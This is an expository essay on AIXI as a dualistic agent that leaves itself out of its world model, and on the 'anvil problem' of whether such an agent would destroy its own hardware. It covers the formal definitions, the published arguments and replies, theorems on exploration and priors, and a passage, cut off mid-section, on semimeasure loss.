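# Dualistic agents that omit themselves from their world models, and the anvil problem

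## How AIXI is defined and in what sense it stands outside its world

A dualistic agent is one that theorists model as separate from its environment, linked to it only by the actions it sends out and the percepts it receives. An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about, so that world can alter it, damage it or switch it off. Every real computer is embedded, yet much of the mathematics of rational choice describes dualistic agents. The best-known example is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in March 2000 in a 62-page report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Nobody can run AIXI, but its definition specifies what an agent with unlimited computing power would do if it started with only a preference for simple explanations. Critics have argued that such an agent, installed on a real machine,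 might drop an anvil on its own computer without foreseeing any harm, and that the same failure of foresight might leave it with no reason to resist being switched off. Both claims depend on exactly what the definition omits.

### The loop of actions and percepts

AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $e_k$, made up of an observation $o_k$ (a camera image, say) and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all earlier cycles, $a_1e_1 \ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. The agent's task is to maximise its total reward up to a last cycle $m$. In a series of chess games where only a win brings reward, an agent that maximised only its next reward would play very badly.

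Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. One shared tape carries actions from the agent to the environment, and another carries percepts back. Each machine also has a work tape that the other can't read or write. The model is dualistic because the environment can affect the agent's working memory only through percepts, and the agent's calculations can affect the environment only through actions. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the same separation as a wall with two slits, one for sensory data and one for motor signals.

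In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and has no reason to suspect that the game is simulating the player. Wyeth and Hutter consider the central point to be that the agent's policy is fixed and no event in the environment can overwrite it, although the agent's actions change with its percepts.

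In this theory, an environment is a function that takes a sequence of actions and returns probabilities for sequences of percepts. The notation $\nu(e_{1:k} \,\|\, a_{1:k})$ stands for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_k$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_k$. Percepts cannot depend on actions that the agent has yet to take. The double bar marks the actions as conditions, to which $\nu$ assigns no probability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, warn against reading an environment as a joint distribution over actions and percepts. One of AIXI's blind spots follows directly from the fact that environments assign no probability to actions.

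### From one known environment to a mixture of them all

Suppose an agent has a full description of its true environment, $\mu$. With finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, there are finitely many ways to behave, so the agent can calculate the expected total reward of each and choose the best. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and considers it unremarkable. AIXI is defined for the case where $\mu$ is unknown, and uses a weighted mixture of all the candidate environments in its place.

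The candidate environments make up the agent's hypothesis class, the set of environments to which it can assign nonzero probability. AIXI's class, written $\mathcal{M}$, contains every lower semicomputable environment, meaning one whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall and approach the true value, even if no one can tell how close they are. Every environment that an ordinary program can simulate meets this condition, including random ones. The class also includes environments whose probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, as happens when a program may stop producing output. The size of this gap, called the semimeasure loss, bears on how AIXI represents its own death. Leike and Hutter call it a rather weak assumption that so large a class contains the true environment, which is fair for a world that the agent watches from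 outside.

Each environment then receives a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. One extra bit halves the weight. An environment that takes ten bits more to describe than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. This is the simplicity prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and it turns Occam's razor into a number. The lengths depend somewhat on the choice of a reference machine, the programming language in which one writes the descriptions. The weighted sum of all the environments is the mixture $\xi$:

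$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

AIXI learns by multiplying each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the latest percept, then rescaling the weights. Before cycle $k$, after percepts $e_{<k}$ and actions $a_{<k}$, the weight of $\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})\,/\,\xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})$. An environment that ruled out something the agent has seen gets weight zero. Hutter proves that for any computable $\mu$, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$ with probability 1, and remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in the proof. The result covers the actions the agent actually takes and guarantees nothing about the effects of actions it has never tried.

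The last ingredient is the choice of action. In cycle $k$, AIXI takes

$$a_k \;=\; \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The mixture $\xi$ gives the probability of a complete sequence of percepts given a complete sequence of actions, with those before cycle $k$ taken from the history. The square brackets contain the total reward from cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$, where $r_i$ is the reward part of $e_i$. Each $\sum_{e_i}$ averages over what the environment might return in cycle $i$. Each $\max_{a_i}$ takes the value of the best action given everything up to that point, on the assumption that the agent will choose it. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*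 (2009) explains that maximising and averaging have to alternate in order of time, much as a chess program alternates between its own moves and its opponent's. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

Some texts replace $\xi$ with a sum over programs $q$ that output the percepts when given the actions, weighting each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length. The two mixtures agree up to a constant factor. Other texts use an infinite horizon and discount later rewards to keep the total finite.

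*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as maximising expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for exponentially more. The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence is this same average, so AIXI scores highest on it by definition. A high average guarantees little about performance in any single environment. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the first action determines whether the agent receives reward 1 for ever or reward 0 for ever. The good action in one is the bad action in the other, so every agent fails completely in one of them.

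### A decision with two environments

A toy version of AIXI with only two environments in its class shows how the parts work together. The agent has two buttons and three presses left. Each press of the left button gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. Each press of the right button gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. If A takes 2 bits to describe and B takes 3, their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, which normalize to starting probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

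For a single press, the left button is better because it gives a certain reward of 0.5, while the right button's expected reward is 1/3. With three presses to go, the comparison changes because pressing right also reveals which environment the agent is in. If the reward is 1, the agent rules out environment A, which gave that percept probability zero, and presses right twice more. If the reward is 0, it rules out B and switches to the left button. Pressing left gives no information because both environments predict the same reward of 0.5.

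| Plan for three presses | Total in A | Total in B | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left, left | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right, right, right | 0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Right, left, left | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Right, then whichever button the result favours | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |

The agent presses right. If it compared only fixed sequences of actions, it would press left, because the best such sequence is to press left every time. Soares summarises AIXI as a comparison of such sequences, but taken literally that describes a different agent, one that ignores the value of what it could learn along the way. AIXI's formula accounts for that value by alternating $\max$ and $\sum$. Because of this alternation, the 1.67 is correct only if, on the second and third presses, an agent that has seen the result and still reasons in the same way is there to choose the button.

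### Three ways in which AIXI leaves itself out

People who say that AIXI "has no self-model" may mean any of several things, and they have different consequences.

The most technical one concerns computation. AIXI's own algorithm is too hard to compute to appear in its hypothesis class. Computer scientists rank problems that no program can solve outright by how close a program can come. Lower semicomputable quantities, which a program can approach steadily from below, rank fairly low in difficulty. Limit-computable quantities rank higher, because a program may revise its answer up and down before it settles, and it never signals that it has settled. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit-computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly equal value, and detecting such a tie is harder than estimating the values. They also constructed a limit-computable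 version that comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward, but no program that must halt with an answer can find even such a nearly optimal policy. The agent is therefore harder to compute than the worlds it can consider. If AIXI existed inside a universe, an exact description of that universe would have to include AIXI's calculations, and no member of $\mathcal{M}$ can carry those out. Bensinger (2014) concludes in *The Problem with AIXI* that two physically identical AIXI agents that met could never fully understand each other.

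AIXI requires infinite computation, but Soares argues that the same difficulty arises in machines that someone could build. Suppose a predictor considers only environments whose descriptions are shorter than $l$ bits and which run for at most $t$ steps per turn. To work through all of them, it must itself run for more than $t$ steps per turn. Any world that contains the predictor then also needs more than $t$ steps per turn, so the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence.

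Soares offers AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, as an example of such a predictor, but it fits only loosely because AIXItl puts its limits on policies rather than on worlds. It considers all programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle, each of which must output an action and an estimate of its future reward. A program qualifies only if there is a proof, of limited length, that its estimates never exceed its actual expected reward under $\xi$. In every cycle, AIXItl runs all the qualifying programs and copies the action of the one with the highest estimate, which takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Since AIXItl is an ordinary program, the full mixture $\xi$ against which the estimates are judged includes a world with a running copy of AIXItl in it. But AIXItl cannot find itself among the candidate policies, because it takes far more than $t$ steps per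 cycle. The computability gap is thus a strict theorem about AIXI and returns in a bounded form for agents that cap the size of the worlds they consider, but it does not carry over unchanged to every approximation.

A deeper omission would remain even if AIXI's algorithm were easy to compute, because AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs and don't explain them. Each $\nu$ in the class specifies what would follow from each possible action, but not which action AIXI will take or why. The reweighting rule changes the weights only in response to percepts. If a cosmic ray struck AIXI's processor and caused a strange action, the action itself would not count as evidence for any hypothesis. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call agents of this type decoupled in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Such an agent can hold beliefs about environments full of other agents, but it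 never appears in them itself. The paper's proposed agent, one of several AIXI variants that do model themselves, predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

Because the action is the only thing that passes from agent to environment, the model also omits any other effect the agent has on the world. Soares illustrates this with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It could also crack the box open and take all ten, but this requires a very long calculation, and the box contains a thermometer that destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The outcome depends on how much the agent computes as well as on what it does, so no function from actions to percepts can describe the game.

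Finally, AIXI plans as if the same intact rule will choose all its later actions. Each later $\max$ in the formula stands for a future choice by an undamaged AIXI with a complete memory of the history and the same goal. No branch has a damaged or rewritten agent, or no agent at all, making the choice in cycle $k+5$. The figure of 1.67 in the button example depended on this assumption. AIXI can represent a loss of control over the world, because the class contains environments in which, after some event, the buttons stop working and every action leads to the same percepts. But it cannot represent a change in whatever chooses its actions.

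An agent can have some of these omissions without the others. One could enlarge the hypothesis class until it contained AIXI's algorithm and still treat actions as unexplained inputs. An agent could also predict its own actions and yet plan as though its decision rule could never change. The second and third omissions matter most for the anvil problem, because the problem is that a physical event can stop the agent from choosing, which would be just as true of a very simple agent.

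### What AIXI can still model

AIXI can still learn about its body. Suppose it runs on a computer that controls a robot with a camera. When certain actions extend the robot's arm, the camera shows it moving, and a short program can express this regularity in the percepts. If the arm jams, or someone swaps the wires so that the signal for "left" moves it right, AIXI can learn the new rule from what it sees. It can also learn about faults in the camera, because they show up in the images. Hutter expected in 2003 that a robot that maximises reward would also look after its parts, since malfunctioning parts would reduce its reward.

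AIXI can also learn about its substrate, the hardware that carries out its computation. Suppose engineers scan the memory chips while AIXI is running and show the result on a monitor in front of the camera. AIXI could predict much of the display from its history, because the chips store that history. Other parts would reflect the calculation of its next action, and AIXI could model these only approximately, for the computability reason given above. But it could still learn where the chips are, what they are made of, and that their contents change in step with its actions.

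AIXI could not model the chips as the source of its actions. Each hypothesis must treat the action as free, whatever state it assigns to the chips. If a hypothesis contains a simulated chip that is about to issue "left", it must still specify what happens when the action is "right". At best, then, AIXI can model the chips as responding to its actions, like a gauge in a video game whose needle moves when the player presses a button.

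This distinction settles part of an argument that has run since 2014. Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* contends that AIXI's hypothesis space does not include the possibility that its future behaviour depends on the changeable physical object that holds its memories. One commenter replied that the space includes anything a computer program can express, by definition. Another, a statistician who writes as Cyan, pointed out that the hypotheses are programs that may simulate an entire universe, including one where the agent does not exist. The commenters are right that AIXI can represent objects in the world, including its memory chips and their destruction. But Bensinger is right that it cannot represent its behaviour as depending on those chips, because its action stays an outside input however rich the simulated universe becomes.

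### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast the two types of agent. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom". Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and offer AIXI as the theory of how they work. They describe the computability gap by saying that AIXI is made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the environments it considers.

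Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. No clean line separates what she perceives and does from everything else that happens. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, let alone of every world she might be in. She can think about and improve herself. She is made of the same material as the things around her, so they can break or change her.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they set up AIXI partly as a foil, but they credit it with giving "the best action" a clear meaning, which Emmy still lacks. For Alexei, the game is a function, so he can feed it each action in turn and compare the results. Emmy has no such function, because her action is itself a fact about her world. Only one action will ever occur, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks what would have happened if she had acted differently. AIXI's formula needs those comparisons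 at every $\max$. The assumption that the agent stands outside its world makes its optimal behaviour well defined, but it also keeps the agent's own hardware from ever appearing as the cause of what it does.

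## The argument that such an agent would destroy its own hardware

In March 2008 a reader of the blog Overcoming Bias remarked that anyone with enough computing time could build a working AI from AIXItl. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this was false. Sooner or later, he wrote, both AIXI and AIXItl would "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". He meant that they would do this to test some hypothesis that the act should bring reward, because neither can conceive of an outside event changing the structure of its own computation. *Anvil Problem*, Fox's entry in the AI Alignment Forum's online encyclopedia, dates the comment to 15 March and places it under the essay "Qualitatively Confused", now on LessWrong.

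Yudkowsky added that the mathematics of AIXI assumes the agent always gets a chance to recover its losses. This is true only of some theorems about how well such agents perform, not of AIXI's definition. AIXI's hypothesis class contains many environments with permanent losses, including Hutter's pair in which the first action determines the reward forever.

In a 2012 book chapter, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wrote that AIXI's definition assumes the agent will always choose the maximising action, even after something has predictably destroyed the machine that runs it. They concluded that AIXI would not care about an anvil about to fall on it. This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, since an agent that fails to avoid a falling anvil may still have no reason to drop one on itself.

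Rob Bensinger developed the argument at length in *The Problem with AIXI* (March 2014), a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI who proposes one repair after another. Bensinger treats the anvil as a symptom of a more general problem. He wants an AI to be able to reason about any change to its own architecture, and he expects sensible beliefs about death to follow without a special rule. He also argues that any machine that approximated AIXI would have the same fault, because the fault comes from how AIXI forms and weighs hypotheses, not from its infinite computation.

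### The premises

Neither Yudkowsky nor Bensinger set the argument out in numbered steps, but it needs roughly these:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a rule that turns sequences of actions into probabilities for sequences of percepts.
2. When AIXI plans, it assumes that the same intact rule will choose all its later actions.
3. So no hypothesis, and no branch of a plan, says that breaking a particular object would end the agent's choosing.
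4. AIXI therefore lacks the reason that a well-informed embedded agent has for sparing the computer it runs on.
5. Without that reason, curiosity or a small expected gain can lead AIXI to drop an anvil on the computer.

The premise about hypotheses rests on AIXI's treatment of its actions as inputs that need no explanation. Bensinger relies mostly on the premise about planning, which comes from the formula. He argues that an agent that learned to predict the readings of a sensor pointed at its own memory chips would still expect its future actions to result from having updated on its present memories.

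The argument does not depend on the computability gap, because a very simple agent with a short list of candidate worlds could satisfy all five premises. The gap matters only to a defender who hopes to find an exact copy of AIXI inside one of the hypotheses.

The conclusion is that AIXI *can* drop the anvil, whereas Yudkowsky wrote that it *will*. The first claim does not imply the second, for two reasons. AIXI may have some other reason to spare the computer even if it lacks the embedded agent's reason. It also has no curiosity apart from its interest in reward, so it experiments only when the reward it expects from what it might learn exceeds the reward it expects to give up, as with the two buttons. To show that AIXI will drop the anvil, one would have to show that it eventually tries every action that any of its hypotheses recommends.

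### A robot holding an anvil over its server

Suppose AIXI runs on a server in a laboratory. The server controls a robot by radio, and the robot's camera supplies the observations. Researchers send rewards for informative experiments. AIXI has spent months dropping objects onto other objects. The robot now holds an anvil above the server, and AIXI compares opening the gripper with putting the anvil down.

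The agent has seen enough heavy objects land to predict that a falling anvil would crush the casing of its hardware and, if it has learned some electronics, that the circuits inside would stop working. Leaving itself out of its world model does not impair these physical predictions.

The agent must then predict its next percept. There will be none, because the machine that would have received it has been destroyed. Some of AIXI's hypotheses assign the possible next percepts probabilities that sum to less than one, and the shortfall can represent an end of experience, but the others must each predict a next percept. Bensinger suggests several that an AIXI-like agent might expect. If it has only seen a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might expect a clearer view after smashing the camera. If it has studied its hardware,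 it might expect to keep affecting the world by some other means, perhaps lifting heavier objects without a clumsy body in the way.

AIXI then plans onward from each predicted percept, and its plans always have an intact agent making the choices. Suppose that it now earns an average reward of 0.5 per cycle and sorts its predictions into three groups.

| What AIXI predicts after the drop | What it plans to do next | Reward per cycle | Probability |
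|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory carries on, with a broken server in it | Continue experimenting | 0.5 | $1-p-q$ |
| The image goes black and no action has any effect | Anything, since every action is worth the same | 0 | $q$ |
| A better source of reward opens up | Use it | 1 | $p$ |

Ignoring the cycle spent on the drop, dropping the anvil changes the expected reward per cycle by $0.5p - 0.5q$, so AIXI opens the gripper if $p$ is greater than $q$. With $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.01$, dropping the anvil gives an expected reward of 0.505 per cycle, compared with 0.5 for putting it down, so AIXI drops it. If $q$ rises to 0.03, the expected reward from dropping it is only 0.495, so AIXI puts the anvil down and does not destroy the server.

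An embedded agent with an accurate world model would predict that once the anvil crushes the server, the server computes nothing, the robot gets no commands, and nobody is choosing anything. An AIXI that gives the blackout a probability close to 1 will guard the server just as carefully, but for a reason that is false in its details. V_V, a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, described hypotheses that would produce this behavior. In such a world, AIXI's next action is the last one that has any effect. A simulated agent inside the world then takes control, and if the anvil has crushed that agent, nobody is left to obtain the reward.

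Bensinger had already granted part of this in the same discussion, where he wrote that AIXI's hypothesis class includes experts on AIXI who could advise it on how an embedded agent should behave. He objected that such hypotheses did not seem likely to receive a reasonable prior probability. This moves the dispute from what AIXI can represent to how much weight it gives to the blackout, $q$ in the example.

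### Any learner can fall into a trap

Several of AIXI's defenders replied that the anvil illustrates a general danger of learning by trial and error. A trap is a state with permanently low reward that the agent cannot leave. An agent that does not yet know where the traps are may walk into one, whether or not it has a model of itself. V_V raised this objection against Bensinger, and the statistician Cyan wrote that his own children would long ago have been maimed or killed by this sort of mistake if their parents had not taken precautions and watched them.

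Bensinger also published anonymous comments from three AIXI researchers. One wrote that AIXI might well drop an anvil on itself before learning that this was bad, but that the same is true of every learning agent, including humans, whether or not it knows its own algorithm. Another called the dialogue good philosophy but saw no sign that AIXI would run into trouble until it was far more intelligent than humans. This researcher thought that an AIXI able to observe its body would model it well enough to reason about self-modification.

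Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) formalized the objection mathematically in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Much research on learning agents assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is final. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and asked what happens to agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality.

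Write $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$. This is the discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ for the highest value that any policy could achieve from the same point. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

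$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr]=0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

To meet the standard, the agent only has to end up doing as well as any policy could from the situation it has reached. It does not have to make up for its early mistakes. An agent stuck in a trap meets the standard, since no policy would do better there.

The theorem assumes that the agent's value in the true environment does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1, as it would if near-maximal reward for ever were within reach. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, they prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable course of action would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$.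 If the event is the agent's destruction, an agent that keeps getting chances to destroy itself will do so. They call an agent that runs out of such chances incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that can no longer reach any deadly situation has lost most of its ordinary powers.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some computable course of action a few times and then never again. Consider a second environment that behaves exactly like the true one, except that one more try would bring maximal reward forever. This environment is computable if the true one is, so the guarantee must hold there too. But the agent would see the same history in both, so it would also give up in the second environment and repeatedly miss the maximal reward. The gap between its value and the optimum would never close, which contradicts the guarantee. An agent with the guarantee must therefore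 try every computable course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.

If each attempt has at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of destroying the agent, the agent survives $N$ attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 37% after a hundred attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after a thousand. A similar theorem covers agents that are close to optimal only on average over time, provided that the dangerous situation recurs with positive frequency.

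The theorem supports the defenders, because its proof does not depend on whether the agent has a model of itself. The theorem applies to any agent that has the guarantee and cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, but they suggest it could mean, for example, that all future rewards are 0. In that case, even a destroyed agent keeps issuing actions, as a dualistic agent always does.

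### Why AIXI may stop short of the anvil

For asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem comes close to Yudkowsky's claim that the anvil will fall sooner or later. But Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring altogether, which they illustrate with a small version of AIXI.

In their example, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either always gives 0, or gives 0 until some unknown time $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always giving 0, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to its reward changing to 1 at time $i$. It discounts future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step.

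At the start, action 1 has a 1/4 chance of giving a reward immediately. Trying it once and returning to action 0 if it fails has a value of $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$, which beats the 0.5 from never trying. The best policy therefore has to explore early. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 never gives a reward is then 102/103. Even if every other possibility is assigned the maximum value of 1, another try has a value of at most $\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$. That is below 0.5, so the agent never tries action 1 again.

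Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable in a dangerous world. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity.

The anonymous specialists had made related points six years earlier. One saw AIXI's lack of a guarantee as an advantage, because AIXI explores no more than is strictly rational, which might make it easier to control. Versions of AIXI with built-in optimism explore more and would be much harder to control. Another specialist described a drawback: certain environments seem safe to an agent like AIXI and then change, and an agent that has stopped exploring will not discover the change.

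The premise needed to conclude that AIXI will destroy its hardware, and not just that it can, is therefore false. Whether AIXI drops the anvil depends on what it expects to gain and lose at that moment, and it may settle permanently on leaving the server alone. It may also drop the anvil early on, while its estimates are still poor. In the dialogue, Bensinger gives the example of an AIXI that suspects there is a large reward at the bottom of a cliff and jumps to find out. Xia proposes punishing it as it nears the edge.

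As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of doing so falls to zero and that, in the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, provided that it does not look too far ahead. This remedy does not involve self-knowledge either. Mentee's hypotheses are environments of the same dualistic kind as AIXI's, and it avoids reckless experiments because the mentor avoids them.

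### Missing data and a biased prior

Bensinger accepts that ignorance can kill any learner. In the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, a commenter called Peterdjones saw no need to rule out self-destruction completely. He argued that a suicidal AIXI would only waste money, and that people already tolerate some rate of self-harm among humans because lowering it would cost too much. Bensinger replied that the reason for a mistake matters as well as its frequency. An agent might drop an anvil on its head because, like a newborn, it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, or because it is a "Cartesian", his term for a dualistic agent.

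A newborn lacks data that it will get in time, but Bensinger argues that a Cartesian agent starts with a prior that is wrong about its own place in the world and would stay wrong however much it observed. He counts this bias against AIXI because AIXI is supposed to be the standard for a reasoner that errs only when its data are inadequate. He does not count ignorance against it, since nobody could build a physical machine that knows everything, but he thinks designers might be able to remove the bias.

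The distinction is a good one, but the word "bias" covers two faults in AIXI, and evidence affects them differently. The assumption of an intact rule is part of the planning formula. Percepts change only the weights of the hypotheses, so Bensinger is right that data will not help with this fault. The low probability of the blackout is one of those weights, so evidence can in principle raise it.

AIμ is Hutter's agent that knows its true environment in advance, and Bensinger mentions it as an agent designed to make no mistakes from missing data. It plans with the same alternation of $\max$ and $\sum$ as AIXI and makes the same assumption about its later choices, which no data can correct. But if reward stops once the server breaks in its description of the environment, AIμ will keep the anvil away from the server. So the assumption is not enough by itself to make an agent destroy its hardware.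 AIμ's safety does depend on whoever writes the description, who has to decide which percepts to enter for the cycles after the machine is destroyed. If the rewards continued in those cycles, dropping the anvil would look harmless to AIμ.

AIXI has to learn its environment, so the practical question is whether evidence can raise the probability it assigns to the blackout before it tries a fatal experiment. Bensinger agreed that his case depends on something like this. He told Cyan that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI began without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

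Bensinger had two reasons to doubt that it would. First, hypotheses on which experience continues tend to be simpler, so they start with more weight. Second, a person who sees someone else suffer brain damage can draw conclusions about similar beings, including themselves, but in his view AIXI has no grounds for counting itself among the agents it watches. This matters because direct evidence about one's own destruction comes too late for any learner, so a cautious agent can learn about it only from indirect evidence of this sort.

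### How far AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior

The argument depends heavily on one probability, which AIXI's definition does not fully fix. The simplicity prior depends on the choice of reference machine. For pure prediction, this choice matters little because changing the machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

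Their main example is a dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy $\pi$ and any small number $\varepsilon > 0$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. At the first departure from $\pi$, it sends the agent to what Leike and Hutter call hell, with reward 0 for ever. Then define a new mixture

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

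This still gives some weight to every environment in the class, so an agent that maximises reward under $\xi'$ is still an AIXI agent. While the agent follows $\pi$, the hell environment $\nu$ and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so no evidence can change their relative probabilities, and $\nu$ keeps a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 otherwise, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. As long as the expected value of following $\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, following it is the only optimal action. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell, and it would depart only if the expected value of following $\pi$ were 0.01 or less.

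The result applies to the robot and its server. If $\pi$ is a policy of never letting anything heavy fall on the server, the resulting AIXI puts the anvil down. If $\pi$ is a policy of dropping the anvil in cycle 100, the resulting AIXI drops it in that cycle, provided $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The two agents use the same planning formula and hypothesis class, and they leave themselves out of their world models in the same ways. Those omissions alone therefore cannot show whether AIXI will destroy its hardware.

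A second construction, the indifference prior, removes the agent's preferences. Leike and Hutter assume an agent that cares only about its first $m$ cycles. With two possible actions, the new reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a list of which of the agent's actions to swap. Since all such lists are equally likely, the swaps cancel out the effect of the agent's actions on the predicted percepts. Every policy is then optimal, so whether this AIXI drops the anvil depends only on how it breaks ties.

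Both priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind them should be regarded as unnatural. The indifference prior's machine is easy to recognize as unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss by the usual test, which asks how many extra bits one machine needs to imitate another. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run everything the ordinary machine runs. There is also no agreed natural machine to compare it with. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010, using the probability that one machine would simulate another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

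The dogmatic prior also complicates Bensinger's division between missing data and a biased prior, because here the bias causes the data to be missing. The agent could refute the threat of hell with one harmless act of disobedience, but it never disobeys because it believes the threat. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration and show that Bayesian reinforcement learners in general have this weakness, so the cause cannot be AIXI's omission of its own hardware from its world model.

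One reader of Yudkowsky's comment suggested giving AIXI a sense of self by writing into its prior a rule that all further rewards will be zero unless certain parts of the physical world survive. In the robot example, this rule would raise the probability of the blackout close to 1 before the first experiment. It is hard to specify which parts of the world the rule should cover, and what it means for them to survive, in terms that suit an agent whose hypotheses do not assume the laws of physics.

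## How AIXI represents the end of its own experience

AIXI can expect its percepts to stop, though critics have often said otherwise. Bensinger writes in *The Problem with AIXI* that death is the one thing an AIXI-like agent implicitly knows cannot happen, and a commenter there wrote that AIXI does not believe its input sequence can ever stop. Cole Wyeth, a co-author of Hutter's, corrected this in a much later comment. Some of the programs behind AIXI's hypotheses eventually run forever without producing more output, and under such a hypothesis the history ends.

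Hutter could not have excluded programs that stop producing output, because determining whether an arbitrary program will continue is a form of the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) explain in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, as a result, no lower semicomputable probability distribution can cover all the computable ones. AIXI's mixture therefore has to include environments whose probabilities may sum to less than 1.

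### The missing probability

Semimeasure loss is the size of this shortfall. After the history $h_{<t}$ and the action $a_t$, the loss of environment $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) \;=\; 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

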